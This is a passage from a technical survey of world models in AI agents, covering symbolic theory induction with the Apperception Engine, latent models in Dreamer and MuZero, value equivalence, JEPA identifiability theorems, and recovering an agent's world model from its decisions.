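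An agent can find such rules by trying every relation it already knows. In *Learning to Understand by Evolving Theories*, Müller and Thosar (2013) do this for a robot that has to learn what its own commands mean. Their program, EVOLT, compares the robot's measurements before and after a command and looks for arithmetic or spatial relations that could explain the change. For example, if a command with the parameter 2 changes a position from 2 to 4, it might add its parameter to the position or multiply the position by it. If the same command with the parameter 3 later changes the position from 4 to 7, multiplication is ruled out and addition remains.

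EVOLT keeps only the explanations that fit every observation, so a single faulty measurement, or a move straight ahead that happens to leave one coordinate unchanged, can eliminate the right one. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of measurements. EVOLT can only relate quantities that the robot already measures, so its explanations can't include anything unseen.

*Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) presents the *Apperception Engine*, a program that takes a short stream of readings and returns a theory that generates it. A theory consists of objects, facts that hold at the start, rules and constraints. *Static rules* determine what else is true at the same moment, *causal rules* determine what will be true at the next, and constraints specify which facts exclude each other. A fact remains true until an incompatible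 fact becomes true, so the theory needs rules only for changes.

For example, suppose two sensors, A and B, give these readings over ten time steps, with some missing:

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| B | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

Evans and colleagues give three theories of this stream. In the first, each sensor cycles through three hidden states, two of which turn it on and one of which turns it off. In the second, an unseen third sensor, C, forms a ring with the other two, and at each step every sensor takes the value its left neighbour had. In the third, the sensors move around a ring of three cells, two black and one white, and a sensor is on when its cell is black.

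The engine counts the starting facts in each theory, plus the conditions and conclusions in its rules, and selects the theory with the lowest total. The total is 16 for the theory with hidden states, 12 for the one with an unseen sensor and 17 for the one with moving sensors, so it selects the theory with the unseen sensor.

All three theories fill the gaps with the same values and predict the same future readings, so no observation could show whether C exists. The choice among them depends on how the engine counts. For instance, it doesn't count constraints or new kinds of thing, and a different way of counting could change the ranking.

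### The unity conditions

Evans and colleagues don't accept every theory that reproduces the stream. A theory must also meet four *unity conditions*:

- **Spatial unity:** at every moment, a chain of relations connects each object to every other. The relations don't have to be about space.
- **Conceptual unity:** every property or relation belongs to a constraint, such as "each sensor is either on or off, and never both".
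- **Static unity:** the facts at each moment satisfy all the constraints and static rules.
- **Temporal unity:** causal rules connect each moment to the next, and they apply to all objects at all times.

Conceptual unity matters because facts persist until something incompatible replaces them. If "on" and "off" didn't exclude each other, a sensor that had been on at one time and off at another would stay both forever. The theory would then "explain" any sequence of on and off readings by making both true at every moment. For the same reason, the engine can't start from the stream alone and must also be told beforehand which readings exclude each other.

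The unity conditions allow lookup tables. Evans and colleagues prove that every stream has a theory that meets all four conditions, and they do so by building one with a separate hidden property for each object at each time step. This theory is another form of the earlier clock and table, so the engine has to use its measure of theory size to reject it. For a sensor that alternates between on and off for seven steps, the table has a size of 28, while a theory with the two rules "on leads to off" and "off leads to on" has a size of 5.

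*Ablation* tests, in which researchers switch off one part of a system at a time, show how much the conditions contribute. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020) reports that performance deteriorates noticeably without each of the four. The published figures support this only for conceptual unity:

| Version | Cellular automata | Rhythms and tunes | Letter sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full engine | 97.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
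| Without conceptual unity | 5.3% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Without spatial unity | 95.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Without minimising cost | 96.7% | 56.6% | 73.3% |

Removing spatial unity makes little difference, and the figures include no separate tests for static and temporal unity. Removing the preference for simpler theories hurts performance mainly in music. The engine probably does well elsewhere without this preference because it searches small theories first, so the first theory it finds is usually simple.

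### How the engine searches, and how well it does

The engine limits the number of objects, properties and rules, then looks for the simplest theory within those limits. To do this it uses a *solver*, a general program that finds values satisfying every condition in a list of logical conditions. Here, the theory must reproduce the stream and meet the unity conditions. The engine then raises the limits and searches again, until its time runs out. It has to keep searching after it finds a theory, because higher limits may allow a simpler one, such as a theory with an extra object but fewer rules.

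With unlimited time and memory, this search would find the simplest theory. In practice, the engine returns the best one it has found so far. The work grows quickly because the solver must consider every way of assigning objects to a rule's variables. With 11 objects, a rule with three variables can apply in 1,331 ways, and a rule with five in 161,051.

Evans and colleagues tested the engine in five domains on an ordinary desktop computer with a four-hour limit. The average stream in each domain contained fewer than 300 bits. A task counted as solved only if the engine got every hidden reading right.

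| Domain | What the engine observes | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata | Eleven cells in a ring, each changing according to its own value and its neighbours' | 256 | 97.3% |
| Rhythms and tunes | The loudness of each drum or note | 30 | 73.3% |
| Letter sequences | Puzzles such as a, b, b, c, c, d, d, … | 30 | 76.7% |
| Binding | A cellular automaton seen through both light and touch sensors | 20 | 85.0% |
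| Occlusion | Moving objects that sometimes hide each other | 20 | 90.0% |

In the cellular automata, the engine's input didn't specify which cells were neighbours, so it had to infer the layout along with the laws, like the robot with the mixed-up light sensors. For one automaton, two rules were enough, because cells that don't change need no rule.

Neural networks did poorly on the same tasks. Each network had only the one short stream to learn from, so the comparison shows that the engine needs little data, but it doesn't show that the engine would outperform the networks when data is plentiful. The claim of human-level performance on the letter puzzles rests on earlier results from 25 students, and the engine was also given the order of the alphabet.

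Noise is a more serious weakness. Suppose a sensor gives the same reading 20 times except for one mistake at step 3. The engine invents three hidden states that count the steps, so that the theory produces the odd reading at exactly the right moment. Evans and colleagues therefore made a second version that allows mismatches but charges for them:

cost = length of the theory + β × number of mismatches

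where β sets the price of a mismatch. On ten simple sequences, this version was still 88% accurate when 30% of the readings were wrong, whereas the original fell to the level of guessing after any error at all. The improvement has a price when the readings are perfect. The tolerant version needed about 30 of them to find every pattern and the original needed 10, because it is cheaper to dismiss a short sequence as noise than to explain it.

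### Finding symbols and laws together

A camera doesn't deliver readings such as "on" and "off", so Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues (2021), in *Making sense of raw input*, extend the engine to also learn how to turn raw data into symbols. The engine must therefore find part of the mapping between the world and the senses, along with the laws of the world.

A small neural network takes a piece of raw data, such as a patch of an image, and lists the symbols it might stand for. All of the network's weights and signals are 0 or 1, and a unit switches on if at least half of its inputs match its weights. This lets the whole network be written as logical conditions, so the solver can search for its weights and the theory's rules at the same time. If a patch might be either a block or a wall, the solver can choose the option that gives the simpler laws.

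The danger is a network that gives every patch the same symbol. Nothing ever changes in such a world, so its laws are very short. Evans and colleagues prevent this by minimising

size of the theory + Σ log₂(number of different patches that share the symbol)

where the sum runs over every patch in the stream. The second term is the number of bits needed to say which patch appeared, once the symbol is known.

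In their example, the stream alternates between two symbols, *a* and *b*. Each *a* appears as either 00 or 01, and each *b* as either 10 or 11. The engine receives six of these pairs of digits, without labels showing which pairs represent the same symbol. A theory with two alternating symbols has size 5, and each symbol can appear as two different pairs, which adds one bit for each of the six steps, for a total of 11. A theory with a single unchanging symbol has size 1, but that symbol can appear as four different pairs, which adds two bits per step, for a total of 13. The two-symbol theory is better because its total is lower, and the gap grows by one bit with each further step.

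The formula penalizes the bridge differently from the method discussed earlier. It penalizes the network for failing to distinguish things. It adds no penalty for the length of the network's description, since it treats all settings of the weights as equally likely beforehand.

Evans and colleagues first tried the engine on number puzzles made from ambiguous handwritten digits. One was 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 4, 1, which is made of groups of three whose middle number rises. A separately trained network assigned the last image a higher probability of being a 6 than a 1. The engine still classified it as a 1, because no comparably simple theory predicts a 6 there. Its accuracy began to collapse when about ten images in a sequence were ambiguous, with sequences averaging 12 images.

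They then used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a man pushes blocks around a grid. The engine received noisy images of a four-by-four board and the player's moves, and had up to 48 hours for each game. It had to learn both how to recognise the man and the blocks and how they move. The researchers gave it the size of the squares and the number of object types.

From ten recorded games, the engine found three theories that predicted all the remaining steps correctly. One of the three was right for Sokoban boards of any size with any number of blocks. It has twelve rules: four for the man's moves, four that define when he is pushing a block, and four for how a pushed block moves. It doesn't specify whether a move is allowed, for example when a second block is in the way.

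The engine found one fully correct theory from ten games. Full correctness matters because Evans and colleagues wanted laws that an agent could use for long plans, and a model that predicts each step with 99% accuracy has only about a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right. Neural networks improved with more games but never predicted perfectly. But the engine's success depended on a tiny board and on being told the size of its squares.

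In a last experiment, the engine received a continuous string of binary digits with nothing to mark where one symbol ended and the next began. It tried several symbol lengths and numbers of symbols, and kept the interpretation with the best score. In these tests, the best-scoring interpretations were also the ones that predicted the rest of the string correctly. The method can therefore sometimes discover a stream's units as well as its laws, at least when there are few possible units to try.

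### Worlds written as programs

A theory in the Apperception Engine is a small program in a language with only a few kinds of rule. An agent can also describe its world in an ordinary programming language, as a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and a reading. This allows loops, arithmetic and memory, but there are far too many possible programs for a solver to try them all. A language model can propose candidates instead, because it was trained on a great deal of code and can often produce plausible programs.

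The agent improves its program by testing it against the stream:

1. It runs the program on all the actions it has taken and compares the predicted readings with the real ones.
2. At the first mismatch, it gives the language model the program, the actions so far, the prediction and the actual reading.
3. The language model proposes one or more revised programs.
4. The agent runs each revision on the whole stream, so that a repair in one place can't cause an error in another without being noticed.
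5. If several revisions pass, it looks for actions on which they disagree and tries those next.

Suppose the agent has a program for a four-cell corridor, but the real corridor has five cells. The agent starts at the left end and moves right three times. The program predicts "right end" after the third move, but the sensor reads "neither".

The language model might propose three repairs. The first changes the corridor's length from four cells to five. The other two keep four cells and add a rule, either that the third move slipped or that the third sensor reading was wrong. All three revisions reproduce the stream and predict "right end" after one more move right.

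The agent can separate them by making that move and then moving left three times. It will then be in cell 2 and read "neither" in the five-cell program, but in cell 1 and read "left end" in the other two. The sensor reports "neither", so only the five-cell program remains.

Unlike the earlier agent, which could consider only four-cell corridors, this one can consider corridors of any length, because its programming language can describe them. But the programming language can also describe any number of exceptions. A language model could fix every mismatch by adding a line such as "on turn 7, report neither", which would gradually turn the program into a lookup table. To prevent this, the agent needs to prefer short programs or hold back some readings for testing.

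Nothing guarantees that the language model will produce the right program. L* would find the corridor after a limited number of corrections, and the Apperception Engine would find its simplest theory given enough time. A language model may never produce the necessary change, however often the agent queries it, particularly if the world is unlike anything in its training data. But it may also take only a few attempts to find a program so long that an exhaustive search would never reach it.

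Long programs are hard to repair because changing one line may affect everything else. The agent can instead keep many small programs, each of which gives probabilities for one aspect of the next reading, then multiply their predictions and rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose one program gives "right end" a probability of 0.9 and "neither" 0.1. Adding a program that gives both 0.5 doesn't change the forecast, since it scales both equally. Adding one that gives them 0.1 and 0.9 instead cancels the first program, so the forecast becomes 0.5 for each. When the forecast doesn't match the reading, the agent can replace the programs responsible or give them less weight, and leave the others as they are.

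### What a score shows about the model

Researchers can read a theory that the Apperception Engine produces and check it against the true rules, as they did for Sokoban. For most agents, researchers have only a score. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, places agents in interactive environments without explaining how the environments work.

A score on a test like this measures a model together with its *harness*, the software that connects the model to the test. An agent that keeps better notes may interpret its surroundings better, even with the same model.

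Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the agent has an explicit world model. Suppose an agent has to reach the right end of a corridor. It can succeed every time by moving right until the sensor reports "right end", without knowing how many cells there are. If we ask it to stop in the second cell from the right, this habit no longer helps, but an agent that has worked out the corridor's length can do it at once.

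A low score is also ambiguous. An agent may have the right rules and still fail to find a good plan, since planning can be much harder than predicting.

Varied questions about the same world provide better evidence. Evans and colleagues tested their engine on readings hidden at the end of a stream, at the beginning and scattered through the middle. Its results were similar in most cases but clearly worse for the first readings of cellular automata. More than half of the automata erase all trace of their starting state after one step, so the engine could have found exactly the right laws and still been unable to work out how they began.

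## Learned latent models in model-based reinforcement learning

The Apperception Engine searches for a world whose rules a person can read. Most agents that learn from camera images instead adjust a neural network's weights until it predicts well. The state that the network carries from one image to the next serves as the world model's hidden state. This state is a list of *latent variables*, which the network infers and nobody observes directly. Nobody decides beforehand what each one stands for.

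### From Dyna to Dreamer

Model-based reinforcement learning agents learn a model of the world and use it to improve their behaviour. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* traces the approach to Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture, which combined acting, learning a model and planning in one loop. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber implemented the idea with deep neural networks, using a compact internal state, a memory and learned dynamics that an agent could use for control. The later Dreamer series of agents also learns its dynamics in a latent space.

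*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) points out that these agents rely on their models to different degrees. Dyna uses its model to generate extra experience and learns from it as if it were real. Dreamer computes its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions, entirely from imagined experience, so a mistake in its model can directly affect its behaviour.

### The recurrent state-space model

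Dreamer's world model is a *recurrent state-space model*. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, gives the general form. At time *t*, the agent receives an observation xₜ and takes an action aₜ. The model keeps a memory hₜ and a latent state zₜ, and neural networks compute four things:

- **Memory:** hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- **Latent dynamics:** ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ)
- **Encoder:** zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, xₜ)
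- **Decoder:** x̂ₜ ~ p(x | hₜ, zₜ)

The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from". The memory and the latent dynamics together are the transition rule, and the decoder is the bridge rule. The encoder serves as the correction step in a belief update, since it revises the predicted latent state after the observation arrives. To imagine the future, the agent stops using the encoder and feeds each predicted ẑₜ back into the memory. An agent that plans for reward also needs a fifth network, p(r | hₜ, zₜ), to predict the reward.

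In its plain form, the loss that all these networks minimise together is, for each step,

loss = −log p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − log p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + D(q(z | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(z | hₜ))

averaged over latent states drawn from the encoder. The first term is large if the decoder can't reconstruct the observation from the latent state, and the second is large if the model predicts the reward badly. The third is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution, which takes the new observation into account, and the prediction made without it. It trains the dynamics to anticipate the encoder, and it also penalises the encoder for putting things into the latent state that the dynamics could not have anticipated.

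The corridor shows how these terms balance. Suppose the model predicts that the agent is in cell 3 or cell 4, with probability 1/2 each, and that the sensor is right 90% of the time. It reports "right end" with probability 0.9 in cell 4 and 0.1 in cell 3. The sensor now reports "right end". Leaving out the reward, the loss in bits depends on how the encoder responds:

| Encoder's probability for cell 4 | Reconstruction | Divergence | Total |
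|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ignores the reading) | 1.74 | 0 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 (follows Bayes' rule) | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 1 (trusts the reading completely) | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

Bayes' rule gives the lowest total, one bit. This equals the logarithmic penalty for the prediction itself, because the model gave "right end" a probability of 1/2 beforehand. The agent can get below one bit only by predicting better, with improved dynamics or an improved decoder. It therefore learns its transition rule, its bridge rule and its method of updating from a single number. That number is not defined in terms of cells, so if the latent state comes to represent them, it is because they help with prediction.

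### What each training signal keeps

Designers can replace the reconstruction term, and their choice affects what the latent state contains. For example, a robot's camera might show three things: the robot's position in a corridor, which determines its reward; the colour of a lamp, which drifts slowly and does not affect the reward; and a television showing random static.

| Training signal | Position | Lamp colour | Static |
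|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing observations | Kept | Kept | Kept if there is room |
| Predicting reward and value | Kept where it affects reward | Not needed | Not needed |
| Predicting future embeddings | Kept | Kept | Dropped |

Reconstruction lets researchers look at the images the decoder produces. But as He and colleagues note, predicting images accurately takes large networks and uses much of their capacity on irrelevant detail. Reconstruction can also miss relevant detail. If a warning light covers four of an image's 10,000 pixels, a model that leaves it out loses very little reconstruction accuracy.

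Yann LeCun, a leading advocate of predicting embeddings, concludes that reconstruction is never the right objective. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees that reproducing exact pixels should not be the final goal, but recommends reconstruction as a way to find out what a compressed state has lost.

### MuZero and value equivalence

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns to predict only what it needs for planning. It matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi using a learned model instead of the true rules, which AlphaZero used to simulate games. One network turns the current observation into a latent state. A second predicts the next latent state and the reward from a latent state and an action. A third estimates the best policy and the *value* of a latent state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there, with later rewards counting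 for less. MuZero chooses a move using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many action sequences in the model and explores the promising ones further.

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, runs its model through the same actions for *K* steps and compares the results. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) writes the loss as

loss = Σₖ (policy error + value error + reward error), for k = 0 to K

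The predicted policy should match how often the search tried each action. The predicted value should match the real rewards over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the rest, and the predicted reward should match the one the agent received. No term in the loss compares the predicted latent state with the next observation.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supply a theory for this kind of training. They start from the *Bellman operator*, which estimates how good a state is by looking one step ahead:

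T[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γ·v(S′)]

Here *A* is the action a given policy chooses in state *s*, *S′* is the next state, *v* assigns a value to every state, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions *v* if this calculation gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets.

Value-equivalent models can make different predictions about what happens next. Suppose an agent is in the second of three rooms, where the first room has a value of 10 and the other two have a value of 0. The agent's model is too small to store a separate probability for each room, so it stores only the probability of staying put and splits the rest equally between the other two rooms.

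| | To room 1 | Stays in room 2 | To room 3 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True world | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Model with the best fit to the transitions | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Value-equivalent model | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 |

The value-equivalent model predicts where the agent goes less accurately, but it gets the value exactly right. Grimm and colleagues use models of this form to prove that fitting the transitions as closely as possible can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. In their experiments on small tasks, such as navigating four rooms and balancing a pole, agents that planned with value-equivalent models did better than agents that planned with conventionally fitted ones, particularly when the models had little capacity. But if someone moved the prize to room 3, the value-equivalent model above would put the agent's chance of reaching it a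 third too low.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) weakens the requirement further, so that the model need only give the correct value of each policy in every state. If it does this for all deterministic policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the world. The model can still assign arbitrary dynamics to anything that doesn't affect value, such as the background of an image. The robot's model could have the lamp change colour at random, and the plans would be just as good. Merging bisimilar states never allows this, because it preserves every observation.

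They also show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a model's error in this sense. But planning is guaranteed to be optimal only if the model's values are correct for *all* deterministic policies. If the model's value is wrong for just one policy, and that policy is the only optimal one, the planner may never choose it. MuZero learns from the policies it has followed, a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

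### MuZero away from its own policy

To measure how much this matters, He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted with those from the real game.

For the agent's own policy, the models' predictions were very accurate a few steps ahead, but the errors grew steadily with the number of steps. So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their training data. The researchers then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors about the policies that the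 same agents learned later. If a model doesn't predict a higher value for a better policy, searching with it for longer won't help the agent find that policy.

MuZero's search normally tries actions that its learned policy favours. In a further test, He and colleagues removed this guidance, so the search started with equal weight on every action, and replaced MuZero's value estimates with random play inside the model. In Cart Pole this search worked to some extent, though much less well than the same search with the true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely.

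Random play is a harsh test of MuZero's learned model, and in Lunar Lander the search could simulate up to 128 steps although the model had trained on ten at a time. But unguided search did far better with the game's true rules than with the learned model, so the model was at fault. Normally the policy network guides the search, which makes the problem less visible by favoring actions for which the model is more accurate. With this guided search, MuZero performed much better than its policy network alone throughout training. Jinke He and colleagues suspect that the model mainly helps by giving the agent a richer representation of values and policies. They tested only three games, all without randomness or hidden information, and caution that their findings may not apply to systems with other training signals.

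### Predicting embeddings

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, uses an encoder to turn each observation into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The network learns to predict the embedding of one observation from that of a related one, such as the previous frame of a video, rather than predicting pixels or rewards. The encoder keeps the position and the lamp colour because they persist from frame to frame. It leaves out the static on the television, because storing something unpredictable would make the predictions worse.

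The encoder can *collapse*, giving every image the same embedding, much as the Apperception Engine's network could have given every patch the same symbol. LeJEPA, a version of JEPA that Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, prevents this by pushing the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread in every direction. It pulls the embeddings of related observations together without a separate predictor.

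### Why independent images are not enough

Even a network that predicts perfectly may not have found the variables that generated its observations. Suppose every image depends on two independent quantities, an object's position and its brightness, and each follows a bell curve. If we plot position against brightness for many images, the points form a round cloud. If we then rotate each point about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, the cloud looks the same because each point stays at the same distance, but each new coordinate mixes position and brightness. A decoder that undoes the rotation produces the same images with the same probabilities.

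No number of separate images can show which pair of coordinates is the real one. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs of the general result that nobody can recover latent variables from nonlinear observations without extra assumptions or signals. This problem is the neural counterpart of the one with the blended hidden Markov models described earlier.

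The extra signal can come from time. When an object moves slightly away from the centre of the cloud, its true coordinates change slightly, but the twist also rotates it to a new angle. The twisted coordinates therefore change more from frame to frame, and an encoder trained to produce smoothly changing coordinates won't use them. The signal can also come from interventions. If the robot moves the object without changing the lighting, any part of the representation that stays the same can't depend on the object's position. Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, similarly report that an agent must observe transitions between states, not only the states themselves, to learn representations that mirror the world's symmetries.

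Several methods recover each latent variable separately, up to order and scale, under suitable assumptions about changes over time or about interventions. This ambiguity can be as harmless as renaming hidden states. In an example from *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), two models consistently store a red block and a blue block in opposite slots, but they make the same predictions and lead to the same decisions.

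### A theorem for LeJEPA

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove the first identifiability result for a JEPA. They make four assumptions:

1. The world has *N* independent latent variables *z*, each following a standard bell curve.
2. Each variable changes by the rule z′ = ρz + √(1−ρ²)·η, where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the same for all variables.
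3. The agent observes x = g(z), where *g* may be a complicated nonlinear function.
4. The encoder *f* outputs *N* numbers, which are also independent and follow standard bell curves.

Then the average squared distance between successive embeddings satisfies

E‖f(x′) − f(x)‖² ≥ 2(1−ρ)N

and it reaches this minimum only if f(x) = Qz, where *Q* is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. An encoder that brings successive embeddings as close together as possible must therefore have undone everything nonlinear in *g*.

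The proof splits each output of the encoder into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order functions of the latent variables. From one step to the next, the linear part has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³, so any curvature makes the embedding less predictable. For example, if ρ = 0.9, an output whose variation is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882, and its share of the loss is 0.236 instead of the minimum of 0.2.

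This argument can fail if the variables persist for different lengths of time. Suppose position has a correlation of 0.9 over time and brightness only 0.5. A quadratic function of position has a correlation of 0.81, so it is more predictable than brightness. If an encoder's two outputs only have to be uncorrelated, it would do better to output position and this quadratic function than to encode brightness.

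Klindt and colleagues prove that among worlds with independent latent variables, additive noise, and statistics that don't change over time, the Gaussian is the only distribution of those variables for which every optimal encoder is linear in this way. They admit that observations alone can't show whether the world's real latent variables are Gaussian. They also prove that small departures from the optimum cause only small errors in recovering the variables.

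In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, a linear function of the learned embedding explained over 99.9% of the variation in the true variables when there were up to 2,048 of them. With 4,096 variables, this fell to 66%, but larger training batches restored it to 99.9%.

A second experiment used images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When the researchers drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem, the recovery score reached 0.95 out of 1. When they used recordings of an arm that a trained policy was moving towards goals, the overall score never exceeded 0.5. The recordings broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which violation lowered the score. The poorer recovery also affected planning. When the researchers planned movements as straight lines between two embeddings, the encoder trained on the Gaussian process data produced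 paths about as short as those planned with the true joint angles, while the encoder trained on the recordings produced longer ones.

### Recovering the effects of actions

Zhang and colleagues extend the theorem from an agent that only observes to one that also acts. The next state is z′ = Az + Ba + noise, where the matrix *A* describes how the world changes by itself and *B* describes the effect of the action *a*. The agent needs to learn both *A* and *B*.

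An agent with a fixed habit can't separate the effect of its actions from the effect of the current state. Suppose the true rule is z′ = 0.5z + 0.4a, and the agent always chooses a = z. It then sees z′ = 0.9z, apart from noise. The models z′ = 0.9z, in which actions do nothing, and z′ = 0.1z + 0.8a both fit this data as well as the true rule does. But if the agent does nothing (a = 0) when z = 1, the true rule gives z′ = 0.5, while the two models predict 0.9 and 0.1.

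Zhang and colleagues prove that a JEPA that takes actions as input recovers the state, *A*, and *B* up to a common rotation under two conditions. First, every latent direction must be more predictable than any curved feature, which rules out the problem with position and brightness. Second, the agent's actions must vary in every direction even when the state is the same.

Random exploration provides this variation, but a little of it may not be enough. If the random part of each action has standard deviation σ, a model's error on freely varied actions can be 1/σ² times its error on the agent's usual actions, or 100 times when σ = 0.1. A model can therefore predict the agent's own data well and still be badly wrong about the alternatives that a planner has to compare.

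Their experiments used four nonlinear ways of producing observations and followed this pattern. With no exploration, the models predicted the agent's usual behaviour accurately and other actions poorly. As exploration increased, counterfactual and planning errors both fell sharply. The theory assumes linear Gaussian dynamics, unlimited data and observations that contain the full state, so it does not cover an agent in a corridor where cells look alike.

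### From a rotation to separate variables

Rotating the latent state preserves all its information but can mix its variables. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that should slide a cup to the left without disturbing a knife. If one latent variable combines the positions of both, a correction intended for the cup also shifts the knife.

Their remedy, DSReg, relies on different variables usually affecting different parts of the observation. Suppose the cup's position affects pixels 1 and 2, and the knife's position affects pixels 2 and 3, which makes four links between latent variables and pixels. If we mix the two positions by a rotation of 45 degrees, each mixture affects all three pixels, which makes six links. DSReg looks for the rotation with the fewest links. Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers every variable up to order and sign, provided that no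 two affect exactly the same set of pixels and that effects don't cancel out by coincidence. The method can be applied to a trained network, and they report that it leaves prediction accuracy intact.

*From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) argues for identifying only the latent variables that matter for the agent's task, which requires weaker assumptions than identifying all of them. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) gives a theorem of this kind for models built on the embeddings of an existing vision network. If the model matches the true distribution of neighbouring embeddings and meets several other conditions, it recovers the task-relevant variables up to a linear map and a shift.

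### What good control shows

These theorems do not cover the systems that researchers now use for control. V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel predict embeddings from actions and have done well in visual control and planning. But according to Zhang and colleagues, researchers usually justify this design by its performance, without establishing when the data determine the effects of actions. The goal-directed Reacher recordings, on which recovery was poor, came from the work on LeWorldModel. Klindt and colleagues also tested LeJEPA with an added predictor, like those in these systems, and it recovered eight simulated variables as well as it did without one. They have no proof of recovery with a flexible predictor, which could compensate for a distorted embedding.

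The corridor agent that moved right until it reached the end needed no model. Even when an agent plans with a model, good performance is weak evidence that the model is accurate. The planner only has to rank the best action first among those it considers, and MuZero's search mostly considers actions that its policy already favours. Some model errors can't affect control. Klindt and colleagues prove that if a task's costs don't change under rotation, an agent with rotated latent variables chooses the same actions as one with the true variables.

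As with varied questions about the same world, success at many different goals is better evidence of an accurate model than success at one. Grimm and colleagues show that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as we add policies and functions, until only the true model is left. In the four-cell corridor, the transition rule has 24 unknown numbers, because there are eight combinations of cell and move, each with three free probabilities for the next cell. If we know the rewards, a model that gives correct one-step values for one goal, for both moves in every cell, satisfies eight equations, which leaves at most 16 numbers free. A second, sufficiently different goal leaves at most eight, and a third leaves none.

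This count assumes that we already know the four cells and can check the values exactly, whereas a robot's success or failure shows only whether its choices were good enough. It also requires the agent to try both moves in every cell. An agent that has become good at one task tends to stop doing that, so it may lack the data it needs to correct its model.

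## Recovering an agent's world model from outside

If we knew the exact values an agent assigns to a few goals, we could work out the transition rule of a small corridor. Outsiders rarely know these values. They can watch what the agent does, or they can inspect its network and find long lists of unlabelled numbers.

Researchers have a practical reason to try to recover an agent's world model from outside. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a pizza delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the customer's address. The drone's goal is harmless, but the wrong label will lead it to set the pizza down in traffic. Safety researchers currently rely on the text that AI systems write while reasoning, but Levine notes that newer systems can increasingly reason without writing anything.

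Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the *good regulator theorem* in 1970. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that it only shows that some optimal controller always responds to the same state with the same action. If one action is best in every state, that controller can ignore the world completely. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls, although it is often credited with that idea.

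### Agents that adapt to interventions

Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result about agents that keep making good decisions when someone interferes with their surroundings. They describe the surroundings as a causal network, with arrows from causes to effects. An *intervention* changes a variable directly, for example by setting it to a certain value. The agent learns which intervention has happened, then makes one decision. The observer knows the agent's goal and sees how its decision changes across interventions.

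Suppose an agent has to say whether the lamp in the next room is on, and it scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The lamp is on 80% of the time. An observer tells the agent that, with probability *q*, someone has forced the lamp off. This lowers the chance that the lamp is on to 0.8(1−*q*). A perfect agent changes its answer from "on" to "off" when that chance drops below one half, at *q* = 0.375. If the observer sees the change at 0.375, they can calculate the original probability as 0.5/(1−0.375) = 0.8.

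The same method can reveal what the agent treats as a cause. Suppose the wall switch is usually up when the lamp is on, and the observer says that someone has forced the switch down. If the agent answers "off", it treats the switch as a cause of the light. If such reports never affect its answer, it treats the switch as only an indicator. An agent that knew only how often the switch and the lamp agree could not tell whether the switch was a cause or an indicator.

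Richens and Everitt prove that in almost all environments, an observer can recover the whole causal network behind the agent's score from optimal decisions under every intervention of this kind and every random mixture of them. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the scores but not their average. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

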